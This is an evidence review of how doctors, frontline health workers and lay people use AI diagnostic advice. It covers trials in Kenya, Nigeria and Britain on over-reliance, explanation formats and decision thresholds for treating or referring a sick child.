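Asking for the user's own answer before showing the AI's has the best evidence against over-reliance, and it is also the remedy whose added time has been measured. Under time pressure, Swaroop's participants took 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 41 seconds when they didn't. In 100 puzzles, the AI's recommendation was wrong or inferior in about 40. Participants accepted about 24 of those (59%) when they didn't answer first and about 18 (44%) when they did. Answering first prevented about six bad acceptances and added 1,400 seconds, or nearly four minutes for each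 one prevented. If the AI had been wrong only 10% of the time, with the same rates of over-reliance, preventing each one would have taken about 16 minutes.

Four minutes is worth spending if it prevents a missed pneumonia, and 14 seconds hardly matters to a medic with one casualty. The delay matters more when there is a queue. In 20 minutes, a person who takes 41 seconds per puzzle finishes 29, and one who takes 55 seconds finishes 22, with about the same accuracy per puzzle. At 14 extra seconds per patient, a health worker who sees 60 patients a day would lose 14 minutes, enough time to see several more. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, putting the doctor first added about a minute to a ten-minute case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

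Swaroop and colleagues found that, among the hurried participants who over-relied most on the AI, answering before seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% but only slowed them down on easy ones. The software could therefore show its answer at once when it gives a child a 95% chance of malaria alone, and ask for the worker's view first when malaria and pneumonia are five points apart. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis of part of the data, so it needs repeating. This approach also relies on the software to recognise hard cases, and an overconfident model would show its answer at once even when that answer is wrong.

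Before seeing the AI's answer, a user could commit to their own with one tap on "malaria", "pneumonia", "both" or "not sure". This might take two or three seconds, less time than a full answer to a puzzle takes. We don't know whether so small a commitment protects anyone from anchoring, because a person who taps "malaria" in two seconds has not done the thinking that seems to make the longer version work.

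### A prompt to check the AI

It is quicker to show the AI's answer and ask the user to judge whether to trust it. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu tested this with 20 doctors at a Japanese university hospital in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. Each doctor read 20 cases based on real patients, along with a symptom checker's list of ten diagnoses for each case, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Ten of the doctors also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the AI's list. The experiment was set up so that it was on the list in exactly half of the cases.

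The question didn't help. Doctors who had to answer it were right in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that could be chance. Their answers show why:

| | Doctor said it was on the list | Doctor said it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 87 | 13 |
| Right diagnosis missing | 64 | 36 |

Doctors answered yes 151 times out of 200 and caught only 36 of the 100 incomplete lists. The question may even have increased their trust in the AI. Afterwards they estimated that its lists were right 72.5% of the time, while doctors who weren't asked the question estimated 45%. A safety measure should not have this effect, though with ten doctors in each group the difference could be chance.

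Sakamoto and colleagues did not time the question, but even five seconds would have been wasted, because doctors who had only the AI's list and the patient's history had no way to tell whether the list was complete. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest telling doctors how accurate the AI is before they start, or asking a more specific question, such as where the inconsistencies are. For the child, asking "Is there anything here that malaria doesn't explain?" directs the worker's attention to the fast breathing and the chest, which the worker can check. Answering this would take longer than a yes or no, and its effect on decisions about an AI's list is untested.

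### Updating the user's own probability

A more ambitious remedy is for the software to report the strength of its evidence rather than a separate estimate, then use Bayes' theorem to update the user's own probability estimate.

The worker who started at 60% for pneumonia and saw 40% on the screen shows what this could fix. Splitting the difference gave 50%. But the software's 40% came from a starting figure of 27%, the share of children with fever and cough at this clinic who have pneumonia, and the news that this child breathes fast. Fast breathing occurs in 90% of the children with pneumonia and 51% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.51, or about 1.8. It is evidence for pneumonia. The worker's 60% rested on the chest indrawing, which the software didn't know about. Putting the two together:

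- Odds before counting the breaths = 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5
- Odds after = 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7, which is a probability of 73%

The worker lowered their estimate towards the 40% on the screen, when the evidence behind that figure should have raised it. The weight-of-advice measure can't detect this mistake, because it counts any move towards the AI's figure as use of the advice.

The calculation assumes that chest indrawing and fast breathing are independent among children with pneumonia and among those without it, which is only roughly true. It also assumes that the worker's estimate of 60% did not already take the fast breathing into account. If it did, the right answer is still 60%, but the software would count the fast breathing twice and show 73%. Any error in the user's estimate also carries through to the result. Practitioners in the study by Morgan and colleagues put a woman's chance of pneumonia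 at 80% when it was at most 42%, and a likelihood ratio of 1.8 would raise that 80% to 88%.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, have registered a trial of this method called *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*. About 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants will each read eight cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of each of five diagnoses from the history alone. They will then see the AI's output as either an ordinary probability or an update of their own estimate, with or without a 95% confidence interval, and revise their estimates. The output will be deliberately misleading in half of each person's cases, to test whether the update format or the confidence interval helps people recover from bad advice. The registry lists the trial as not yet recruiting.

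Asking users to estimate probabilities before they see the AI's answer would probably be slow. Witteman and colleagues timed cancer specialists, who needed 21 to 24 seconds for each probability, so estimating five diagnoses would take about two minutes. That could suit a hospital doctor with a difficult patient. For a health worker, questions about the findings the software lacks would be quicker. Tapping "chest drawing in" takes a second or two and lets the software combine both signs without asking for a percentage.

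## What frontline health workers and lay people do with the advice

Most experiments on AI advice recruit doctors, who can check the advice against their own knowledge. A community health worker has less knowledge to check it against, and a parent who reads "malaria 45%, pneumonia 40%" about the three-year-old with fever, cough and fast breathing has almost none. These readers may also leave out facts the software needs.

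### Where lay people lose the answer

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest study of how the public uses language models for medical decisions. Doctors helped the Oxford researchers write ten scenarios, including a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is always breathless and exhausted (University of Oxford, 2026). Nearly 1,300 people in Britain had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they liked, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

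| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | About 95% | About 56% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*.

Many users didn't know which facts mattered and left some out, and GPT-4o named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of its conversations. Many users then left that condition out of their own answers, partly because the replies mixed good suggestions with poor ones. Each step lowered the rate of identifying a relevant condition by roughly 30 percentage points. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) also describes advice that changed dramatically when users worded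 a question slightly differently. Two people gave almost the same account of a headache caused by bleeding around the brain. One reply recommended lying down in a dark room, and the other recommended emergency care.

The participants were acting out an illness, whereas real patients can notice new symptoms and answer follow-up questions about them. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one that asks for the missing facts could recover some of what users leave out. This would help less with the second loss, which depends on how the reply presents the possibilities. A short list with the most likely illnesses first might help, but the Oxford study tested only free conversation. The models chose the wrong next step in more than two out of five scenarios, which would have limited even a user who read the replies perfectly.

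### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

A photograph avoids the first loss because the software receives the evidence directly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether skin spots were melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI model's answer. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two.

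Everyone saw the model's answer. One group saw only the answer and the model's confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
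| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations influenced people most, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. One wrong answer labelled a harmless mole as melanoma, with the explanation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". GPT-4V rarely invented signs and mostly cited real features that were faint or ambiguous, so lay readers would find such errors hard to catch. When the model was right, people trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, even if dermatologists had rated the text as poor.

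Lay people's overall accuracy still rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, because the model was usually right. The average effect of a display is:

- Average change = (share of cases the AI gets right × gain when right) − (share it gets wrong × loss when wrong)

For the written explanation this is 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1, or about 7.6 points, compared with about 4.7 for the confidence alone. By this formula, the explanation does better than the bare answer whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, assuming that people react to each answer in the same way whatever the AI's overall accuracy. The case against explanations for lay readers therefore depends on the harm done by the errors that explanations make more persuasive, since a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary appointment.

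Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, in which they typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph. Unaided, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's help added 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong answers barely lowered accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but accuracy could not have fallen by more than 11.5 points. Their stronger evidence is that 320 medical students on the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

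The same problem affects their finding that the people who deferred most to the AI were also the weakest without it. They counted participants as deferential if those participants were right only when the AI was right. Each person saw two cases where the AI was wrong. Without any deference, someone who is right 70% of the time unaided would get both wrong by chance about 9% of the time, compared with about 78% for a doctor who is right 11.5% of the time.

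Written explanations improved the doctors' accuracy less than the other displays did, though the difference between them and the bare answer could be due to chance. They brought the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, but when the AI was wrong, they moved lay people's confidence further from their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead researcher explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

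Doctors can also rely on wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that a model's help made 46 doctors more accurate on dermatology questions, but also led to reliance on its mistakes. The doctors did not know that some of its answers and citations were wrong. Clinicians seem to get better at checking advice with experience. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) watched 16 hospital clinicians use a system that predicts risk from patient records. Senior clinicians searched the data for reasons to doubt the prediction, while juniors used the system to organise their own analysis. The clinicians became more confident with the system, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

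### Traffic lights in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most patients. Its software, AI Consult, leaves the first decision to the officer. Whenever the officer finishes part of the patient's record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o checks the notes and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the officer may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. AI Consult does not show probabilities or a ranked list.

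*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains how the design came about. Officers had used an earlier version, which gave feedback only on request, in about 60% of visits. The first automatic version had no green tick, so officers waited in case an alert was coming. When the threshold for alerts was too low, officers began to ignore the alerts.

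The researchers randomly gave the tool to about half the officers in each of 15 clinics and compared nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The main results come from the last seven weeks:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
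| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The median visit also became longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

At first the alerts had little effect. Officers with the tool left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, the same as officers whose alerts the software recorded but never displayed. Some responses arrived too late to be useful, and some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and showed each one how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. In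 the first month, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the software had issued red alerts recommending oxygen and another breathing check. It is unclear whether the officer saw them.

The colours tracked the risk of diagnostic error. Reviewers found an error in 46% of visits that ended on red for diagnosis, 35% that ended on yellow and 21% that ended on green. An officer who took green to mean "correct" would still have been wrong in about one in five green visits.

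OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers read only the notes, which were longer when officers had the tool, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing. Patients reported similar recoveries in both groups.

A later randomised trial by a mostly independent team, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), measured patient outcomes. It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more. Reviewers again rated the notes written with AI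 Consult as better. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

An average can obscure the few cases in which the software catches an important problem. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the software had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the problem.

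The trial also shows that people can rely too little on advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them to be entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' choice unjustified in 72% of cases. These officers had three years of training and made their own diagnosis before they saw the software's comments, so their main problem differed from that of the lay people with the skin photographs.

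### A second opinion in Nigeria

A trial in Kano, Nigeria, raises doubts about judging AI help from the notes alone. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas. For each of 660 patients, a worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the patient, and compared the two plans without being told which was which.

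The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points, and useless tests became slightly more common. There is weak evidence that the model prevented a few of the most harmful plans.

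Academic doctors who read only the records of 59 selected patients strongly preferred the revised plans. They may have recognised long-term benefits that the treating doctors undervalued, especially for patients with high blood pressure. Like the Kenyan reviewers, they also couldn't see anything the health worker had failed to write down.

The workers did not filter the advice well. The model made about 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the treating doctor's and 35% would have taken it further away. Workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer and 34% of those that would have taken it further away. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, although they had to fill in an explanation to report one.

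One worker misread the model's advice to make sure that a patient's malaria test was positive before starting treatment, and removed the test from the plan but kept the antimalarial. The patient did have malaria, so the treatment happened to be right, but the same misreading would be dangerous for a feverish child whose test would have been negative. An instruction such as "Do the malaria test now. Treat only if positive" would be harder to misread.

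Better information would have fixed only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's description of each patient instead of the worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the doctor's plan.

The workers knew that their plans would not affect treatment, which may have changed how carefully they weighed the advice. The doctors' plans were also an imperfect standard, because they missed most of the urinary infections and cases of anaemia that later testing found.

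### Charts that skip the diagnosis

Health workers who use WHO's chart for childhood illness don't have to make these judgements. They check a few signs, and each combination leads to a coloured box with a label and a treatment. Pink means urgent referral, yellow means treatment at the clinic and green means care at home. A feverish child with a stiff neck or a general danger sign goes into a pink box called "very severe febrile disease". The worker gives the first doses of an antibiotic and an antimalarial and refers the child, without having to decide between meningitis, severe malaria and blood poisoning.

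A child can be in more than one box, so the three-year-old may be treated for both malaria and pneumonia. The label "pneumonia" here means only that the child breathes fast enough to justify an antibiotic, not that pneumonia is likely. Of 100 children like this one, all would receive amoxicillin and 40 would have pneumonia. The experts who wrote the chart accepted the 60 unnecessary courses so that workers without an X-ray would miss fewer cases.

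Korom and colleagues describe an earlier system at Penda that built decision trees for common conditions into the patient record. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, helped by other efforts to improve quality. But the decision trees covered few conditions, and officers still made many mistakes in history-taking and diagnosis. Agweyu and colleagues add that rule-based tools have had rigid logic and required a lot of data entry.

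A language model can give advice on a much wider range of patients than fixed rules can, but its advice is less predictable. A tool could combine them, using fixed rules for danger signs and first treatments and a model to list what else to consider. The child's safety would then depend less on whether the worker can judge the model's advice.

### Ten test cases

Aletheia, the offline diagnosis tool for sub-Saharan Africa, shows how little evidence can stand behind a good headline figure.

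 Walusimbi and colleagues tested it on ten cases, one for each of ten conditions. The right diagnosis came first in eight cases and was among the first three in all ten. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100% for the second result. When every case is a success, the lower end of this type of interval is:

- Lower end = number of cases ÷ (number of cases + 1.96²) = 10 ÷ 13.84 = 72%

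A tool that leaves the right diagnosis out of its top three for one patient in five would still get a perfect score on ten cases about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A tool would need 73 cases without a miss to raise the lower end of the confidence interval for its accuracy to 95%.

The test was also easier than seeing patients in a clinic, because the researchers drew the cases from the same templates that had generated most of the training data. The result is therefore weak evidence about patients who don't fit a template. For comparison, the paper cites a test of eight symptom-checking apps on 200 written cases. The best app included the right condition in its first three suggestions for 70.5% of cases, compared with 82.1% for general practitioners.

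Aletheia recommended the right tests in only 20% of cases, though the scoring gave no credit for reasonable alternatives. It is also slow. Its three stages each take 40 to 60 seconds on a standard laptop, or two to three minutes in all, and Walusimbi and colleagues estimate that a clinical officer in rural Uganda may have less than five minutes per patient.

The evidence for the tool is thin, but parts of its design are sensible. The first stage mainly asks follow-up questions, and the tool names a likely diagnosis only after someone has entered test results. Ordinary program code blocks requests for drug doses before they reach the model, so the block doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The researchers acknowledge the limits of their test and plan a study with at least 500 patients, and two of them intend to sell the tool.

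### Dispatchers, paramedics and medics

Emergency dispatchers work from a caller's description and cannot examine the patient. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen (Blomberg et al., 2021), software listened to emergency calls and flagged possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who were shown the alert recognised 93% of the flagged calls that turned out to be cardiac arrests, compared with 91% for those who weren't, a difference that could be due to chance. The alert named only one condition, so the trial doesn't show how dispatchers would use a differential diagnosis.

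The clinic studies don't make up for the lack of evidence on paramedics and military medics. Agweyu and colleagues excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care. In Kano, a doctor saw every patient after the health worker did, but a medic treating a bleeding casualty has no second examiner and no quiet room to work in.

None of these trials compared ways of displaying a differential diagnosis either. AI Consult showed a colour and a comment, the Nigerian workers read written feedback, and the Oxford participants had a conversation. The skin study showed a confidence figure beside the AI's answer but did not test the answer without it. The evidence for showing a health worker "malaria 45%, pneumonia 40%" instead of an instruction still comes from studies of other readers and other tasks.

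### Who gains most and who is most exposed

Some people expect AI to help the least trained most, since they have the most to learn from it. Others expect it to harm them most, since they can't tell when it is wrong. A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose a person working alone is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and the person follows the AI with probability d, whether or not it is right. If the person and the AI make their mistakes independently:

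- Accuracy with the AI = d × a + (1 − d) × h
- Change due to the AI = d × (a − h)

With invented numbers for a lay person and a clinician:

| | Lay person | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of following the AI | 70% | 30% |
| Accuracy with an AI that is right 80% of the time | 68% | 73% |
| Accuracy with an AI that is right 35% of the time | 36.5% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong | 12% | 49% |

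The good AI raises the lay person's accuracy by 28 points and the clinician's by 3. When it is wrong, though, the lay person is right in only 12% of cases, because they rarely overrule it. The bad AI lowers the clinician's accuracy more than the lay person's, by 10.5 points compared with 3.5, because the clinician's was higher to begin with.

The harm to a lay person depends largely on what they would have done without the tool. For a parent on a boat with no radio, even a mediocre tool may be better than guessing. A parent who lives near a clinic could instead see a nurse, who makes the right diagnosis 70% of the time. If a confident answer from the bad AI keeps the child at home, the chance of a right diagnosis falls from 70% to 36.5%, and even the good AI is no improvement on the nurse.

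The evidence fits parts of this model. The Nigerian workers accepted helpful and unhelpful recommendations at almost the same rate, consistent with the model's assumption. The lay people judging skin photographs were more accurate overall with the AI but much less accurate when it was wrong. In the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, the least experienced raters gained the most. But the Oxford participants gained nothing from AI models that were about 95% accurate on the full scenarios, because the benefit depends on how accurate the advice is after a lay person has described the symptoms and read the reply. The claim that the least trained gain most is therefore best supported where the software can collect the evidence itself, as with a photograph, or through simple questions such as how many breaths a child takes in a minute.

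The model also treats a person's own accuracy as fixed, but at Penda it may have improved. Among officers with AI Consult, the share of visits in which their first entry in at least one part of the record triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. It stayed between 45% and 50% among the other officers. Those with AI Consult seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. They had hundreds of patients and daily feedback to learn from, unlike a parent consulting a chatbot about one sick child.

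## Unlikely but dangerous diagnoses, and the step from probability to action

If the three-year-old's list is sorted by likelihood, meningitis (2%) comes last, and a hurried reader who treats what is at the top may never reach the illness that needs a hospital. Sorting by danger instead would make readers think meningitis is the most likely illness. The top line would also look much the same for every child with a fever, because almost any fever could have a deadly cause.

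Either order only compares illnesses with one another. The health worker has to decide whether a 2% chance of meningitis is enough to send this child to hospital, and can't decide that from where meningitis ranks on the list.

### How small a probability is enough

Pauker and Kassirer gave the standard method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The action threshold is the probability above which acting does more good than harm. For referral it depends on two quantities:

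- B = how much better off a child with meningitis is if the worker refers
- H = how much worse off a child without meningitis is if the worker refers

If the chance of meningitis is p, referral brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H. It is worth doing when the gain exceeds the loss:

- p × B > (1 − p) × H
- p × (B + H) > H
- p > H ÷ (H + B)

Suppose that a needless referral does 1 unit of harm (the journey, lost wages, a night on a crowded ward) and that getting a child with meningitis to hospital brings 99 units of benefit. Referral is then the better choice when the probability of meningitis is above 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. If a clinic refers 100 children like this one, each with a 2% chance of meningitis, the two who have it gain 198 units in total and the other 98 lose 98. Referring is therefore better than not referring by 1 unit per child on average, even though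 meningitis ranks last among the diagnoses. A screen that rounded 2% down to 0% would hide the reason to refer.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H). Only the ratio of B to H matters, so nobody has to define a unit for them. It is enough to ask how many needless referrals are worth accepting to get one child with meningitis to hospital. The example here uses an invented answer of 99.

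They also warn against counting an outcome twice. If software shows the chance that a child will die of meningitis, instead of the chance that the child has it, that probability already accounts for death, and multiplying by B counts it again. A risk of death should be compared with the harm of treatment divided by the share of deaths that treatment prevents.

Each treatment has its own threshold. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated one for young children in rural Burkina Faso. They estimated that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of the children who have it, and assumed that the drug kills 1 in 10,000 of those who take it, which is probably an overestimate. If only deaths are counted, treating is worthwhile when the probability of malaria is above 0.0001 ÷ 0.037, or about 0.3%. Including the price of the drug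 (1 euro) and a value for each death averted (525 to 3,150 euros) raised the threshold to between 1.1% and 5.4%.

| Illness | Probability | Action | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 45% | Antimalarial | 1.1% to 5.4%, from Burkina Faso |
| Pneumonia | 40% | Amoxicillin | 10%, if H is 1 and B is 9 (invented) |
| Meningitis | 2% | Referral | 1%, if H is 1 and B is 99 (invented) |

All three probabilities are above their thresholds, so all three actions are justified if the worker can learn nothing more about the child.

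Software should add up the probabilities of illnesses that need the same action and compare the total with a single threshold. If a child had a 0.5% chance each of meningitis, blood poisoning, severe malaria and a burst appendix, none would reach the 1% threshold for referral. But if the illnesses exclude one another, their probabilities total 2%, so referral would be right. Software that checked each illness separately would keep the child at the clinic.

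### Looking before referring

A health worker can usually examine the child before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer therefore replaced the single threshold with two. Below the testing threshold, even a positive result would not justify acting, so the worker should do nothing. Above the test-treatment threshold, even a negative result would not justify holding back, so the worker should act without testing. The test is useful only between them. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, both follow from the original threshold and the accuracy of the test:

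- Odds at the testing threshold = (H ÷ B) ÷ positive likelihood ratio
- Odds at the test-treatment threshold = (H ÷ B) ÷ negative likelihood ratio

An examination counts as a test. *Clinical features of bacterial meningitis among hospitalised children in Kenya* (Obiero, Mturi and colleagues, 2021) compared 98 children with meningitis with 12,837 without it. Of the children with meningitis, 80% had at least one of four danger signs (stiff neck, lethargy, impaired consciousness or seizures), compared with 38% of the others. The positive likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.38 = 2.1 and the negative one is 0.20 ÷ 0.62 = 0.33. With H at 1 and B at 99, the testing threshold is about 0.5% and the test-treatment threshold about 3%. The child's 2% probability is between them, so the worker should check for the signs and refer if any is present.

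| What the worker checks | Chance of meningitis if present | Chance of meningitis if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff neck only | 34% | 1.6% |
| Any of the four danger signs | 4% | 0.7% |

A stiff neck is much stronger evidence than the group of signs, but only 19 of the 98 children with meningitis had one. A normal neck leaves the chance of meningitis at 1.6%, still above 1%, so checking the neck alone would never change the decision. If the worker checked all four signs, they would refer about 390 of 1,000 children like this one instead of all 1,000. The balance would rise from 1,000 to about 1,200 units, but four of the 20 children with meningitis would be sent home.

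Obiero and colleagues studied children who were already in hospital. The four signs may miss more cases in a village clinic, where parents may bring a child before the signs appear. Even in hospital, 8 of 33 children whose meningitis was found after admission had none of the four signs when they arrived. Accuracy also varies from place to place. In the Gambia about 20 years earlier, the same signs had identified 98% of cases. In two studies described in *Managing the Sick Child in the Era of Declining Malaria Transmission*, WHO's fuller list of danger signs identified 46% of the children in Kenya who needed referral for any reason, and 86% of those in Bangladesh.

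*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* includes a test's own harm and price in the formulas, which narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile. If checking the four signs took 0.1 units of a busy worker's time, the range would shrink from 0.5%–3% to 0.6%–2.5%. The best test is the one with the largest benefit after subtracting its harm, price and time, and it may not be the most accurate one.

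### What a needless referral costs

The ratio of 99 to 1 is the weakest part of the calculation. If a family lives far from the hospital and a needless trip does them 3 units of harm, the threshold rises to 3 ÷ 102, or 2.9%, and the child should stay at the clinic. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it. The benefit varies too. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, which lowers the threshold for the sickest children.

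Referral helps only if the hospital can treat the child. *Pre-referral rectal artesunate is no “magic bullet” in weak health systems* makes this argument about severe malaria, where a child is likely to die or suffer lasting damage unless every step of care works. If a district hospital properly treats only one in three children with meningitis, B falls from 99 to 33, and the threshold again rises to 2.9%.

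Many families don't go to the health centre when their child is referred. In Uganda, Nanyonjo, Bagorogoza and colleagues (2015) traced 197 children whom community health workers had referred and found that 45.8% had reached the designated health centre (*Estimating the cost of referral and willingness to pay for referral*). The most common reasons for not going were that the child had improved (28%), the facility was closed (25%) and the distance was too great (21%). In Tanzania, families accepted referral for only 174 of 621 severely ill infants (*Management of possible serious bacterial infections in young infants*). The worker therefore needs a plan for children who stay at home. Missed referrals don't by themselves change the threshold for referring, because a family that stays at home avoids the cost of the trip as well as losing its benefit.

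Hospital treatment can also do harm. Baqui, Shahidullah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 7,001 infants under two months old to hospital or outpatient treatment (*Inpatient versus outpatient management of young infants with a single low-mortality-risk sign*). Each infant had one of three lower-risk danger signs, such as fever. About 8% of each group had poor outcomes, but 0.7% of the hospital group died, compared with 0.3% of the outpatients, possibly because fewer outpatients caught infections in hospital. The outpatients still received antibiotic injections and close follow-up, and only 32 infants died in total.

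We can use that difference of 0.4 points to roughly check the invented ratio. If hospital treatment saves 40 of every 100 children with meningitis (also invented) and needless admission kills 0.4 of every 100 children without it, the threshold is 0.4 ÷ 40.4, or about 1%. A three-year-old is less vulnerable than a newborn, so the true harm is probably smaller, at least in deaths.

A drug's cost can reverse the decision to treat. For people aged five and over in Burkina Faso, Bisoffi and colleagues put the threshold for malaria treatment at 7.1% when they counted only deaths. Including the standard drug's cost raised it to 52.5% at the higher value for a death averted. At the lower value, the drug was not worth its price even for someone who certainly had malaria.

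Every referral rule implies a threshold, so none of this is a reason to avoid them. In Obiero and colleagues' hospital, 1.6% of the children with a danger sign had meningitis. Sending all such children for a lumbar puncture (a needle in the lower back to collect spinal fluid) means accepting dozens of punctures for each case found, and writing that ratio down lets people debate it.

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to set a threshold by weighing harms. Groups of postgraduate students, mostly doctors, listed and discussed the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly not acting, and then each student divided 100 points among them. The share given to acting wrongly is the threshold, as in H ÷ (H + B). Four groups put the threshold for treating drug-resistant tuberculosis between 50% and 53%, after one of them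 revised its first answer of 61%. For switching HIV treatment, one group arrived at 24% and another at 42%. When students judged case descriptions of tuberculosis instead, their decisions implied a threshold of 36%.

The method doesn't give one right threshold, and it may work badly for meningitis. A threshold of 1% there would require people to give all the harms of a needless referral a single point in total. But the method would let a district's health workers and parents set the threshold, and Jacobs and colleagues argue that each setting needs its own anyway.

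### Whose probability

A threshold is useful only if the probability compared with it is reasonable, and clinicians' estimates are often far too high. Morgan and colleagues surveyed practitioners including 48 nurse practitioners and 13 physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but do not have medical degrees.

| Case, before any test | Evidence | Trainee doctors | Fully trained doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
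|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in a woman with cough and fever | 25–42% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Heart disease in a woman of 43 with unusual chest pain | 1–4.4% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Breast cancer at a routine visit | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The three groups made similar errors for pneumonia, but the nurse practitioners and physician assistants made the largest errors for the two unlikely diagnoses. Only 61 of them took part, and their answers varied widely. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, the Istanbul doctors' estimates were more than ten times too high in 13 of 18 cases.

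Errors of this size matter most when the threshold is low. Suppose a child has a 0.2% chance of meningitis but the worker believes it is 2%. The worker refers the child expecting an average gain of 1 unit, but the average result is a loss of 0.8 units.

Newman and Kohn (2018) suggest in the draft textbook chapter *Cognitive Errors in the Diagnostic Process* that clinicians asked for a probability usually report how worried they are. In the chest-pain survey where doctors' probabilities added up to 137% on average, the doctors gave a torn aorta a 16% chance, more than acid reflux or anxiety, which are much more common. A doctor who raises the probability because an illness is dangerous, and then lowers the threshold for acting for the same reason, counts the danger twice.

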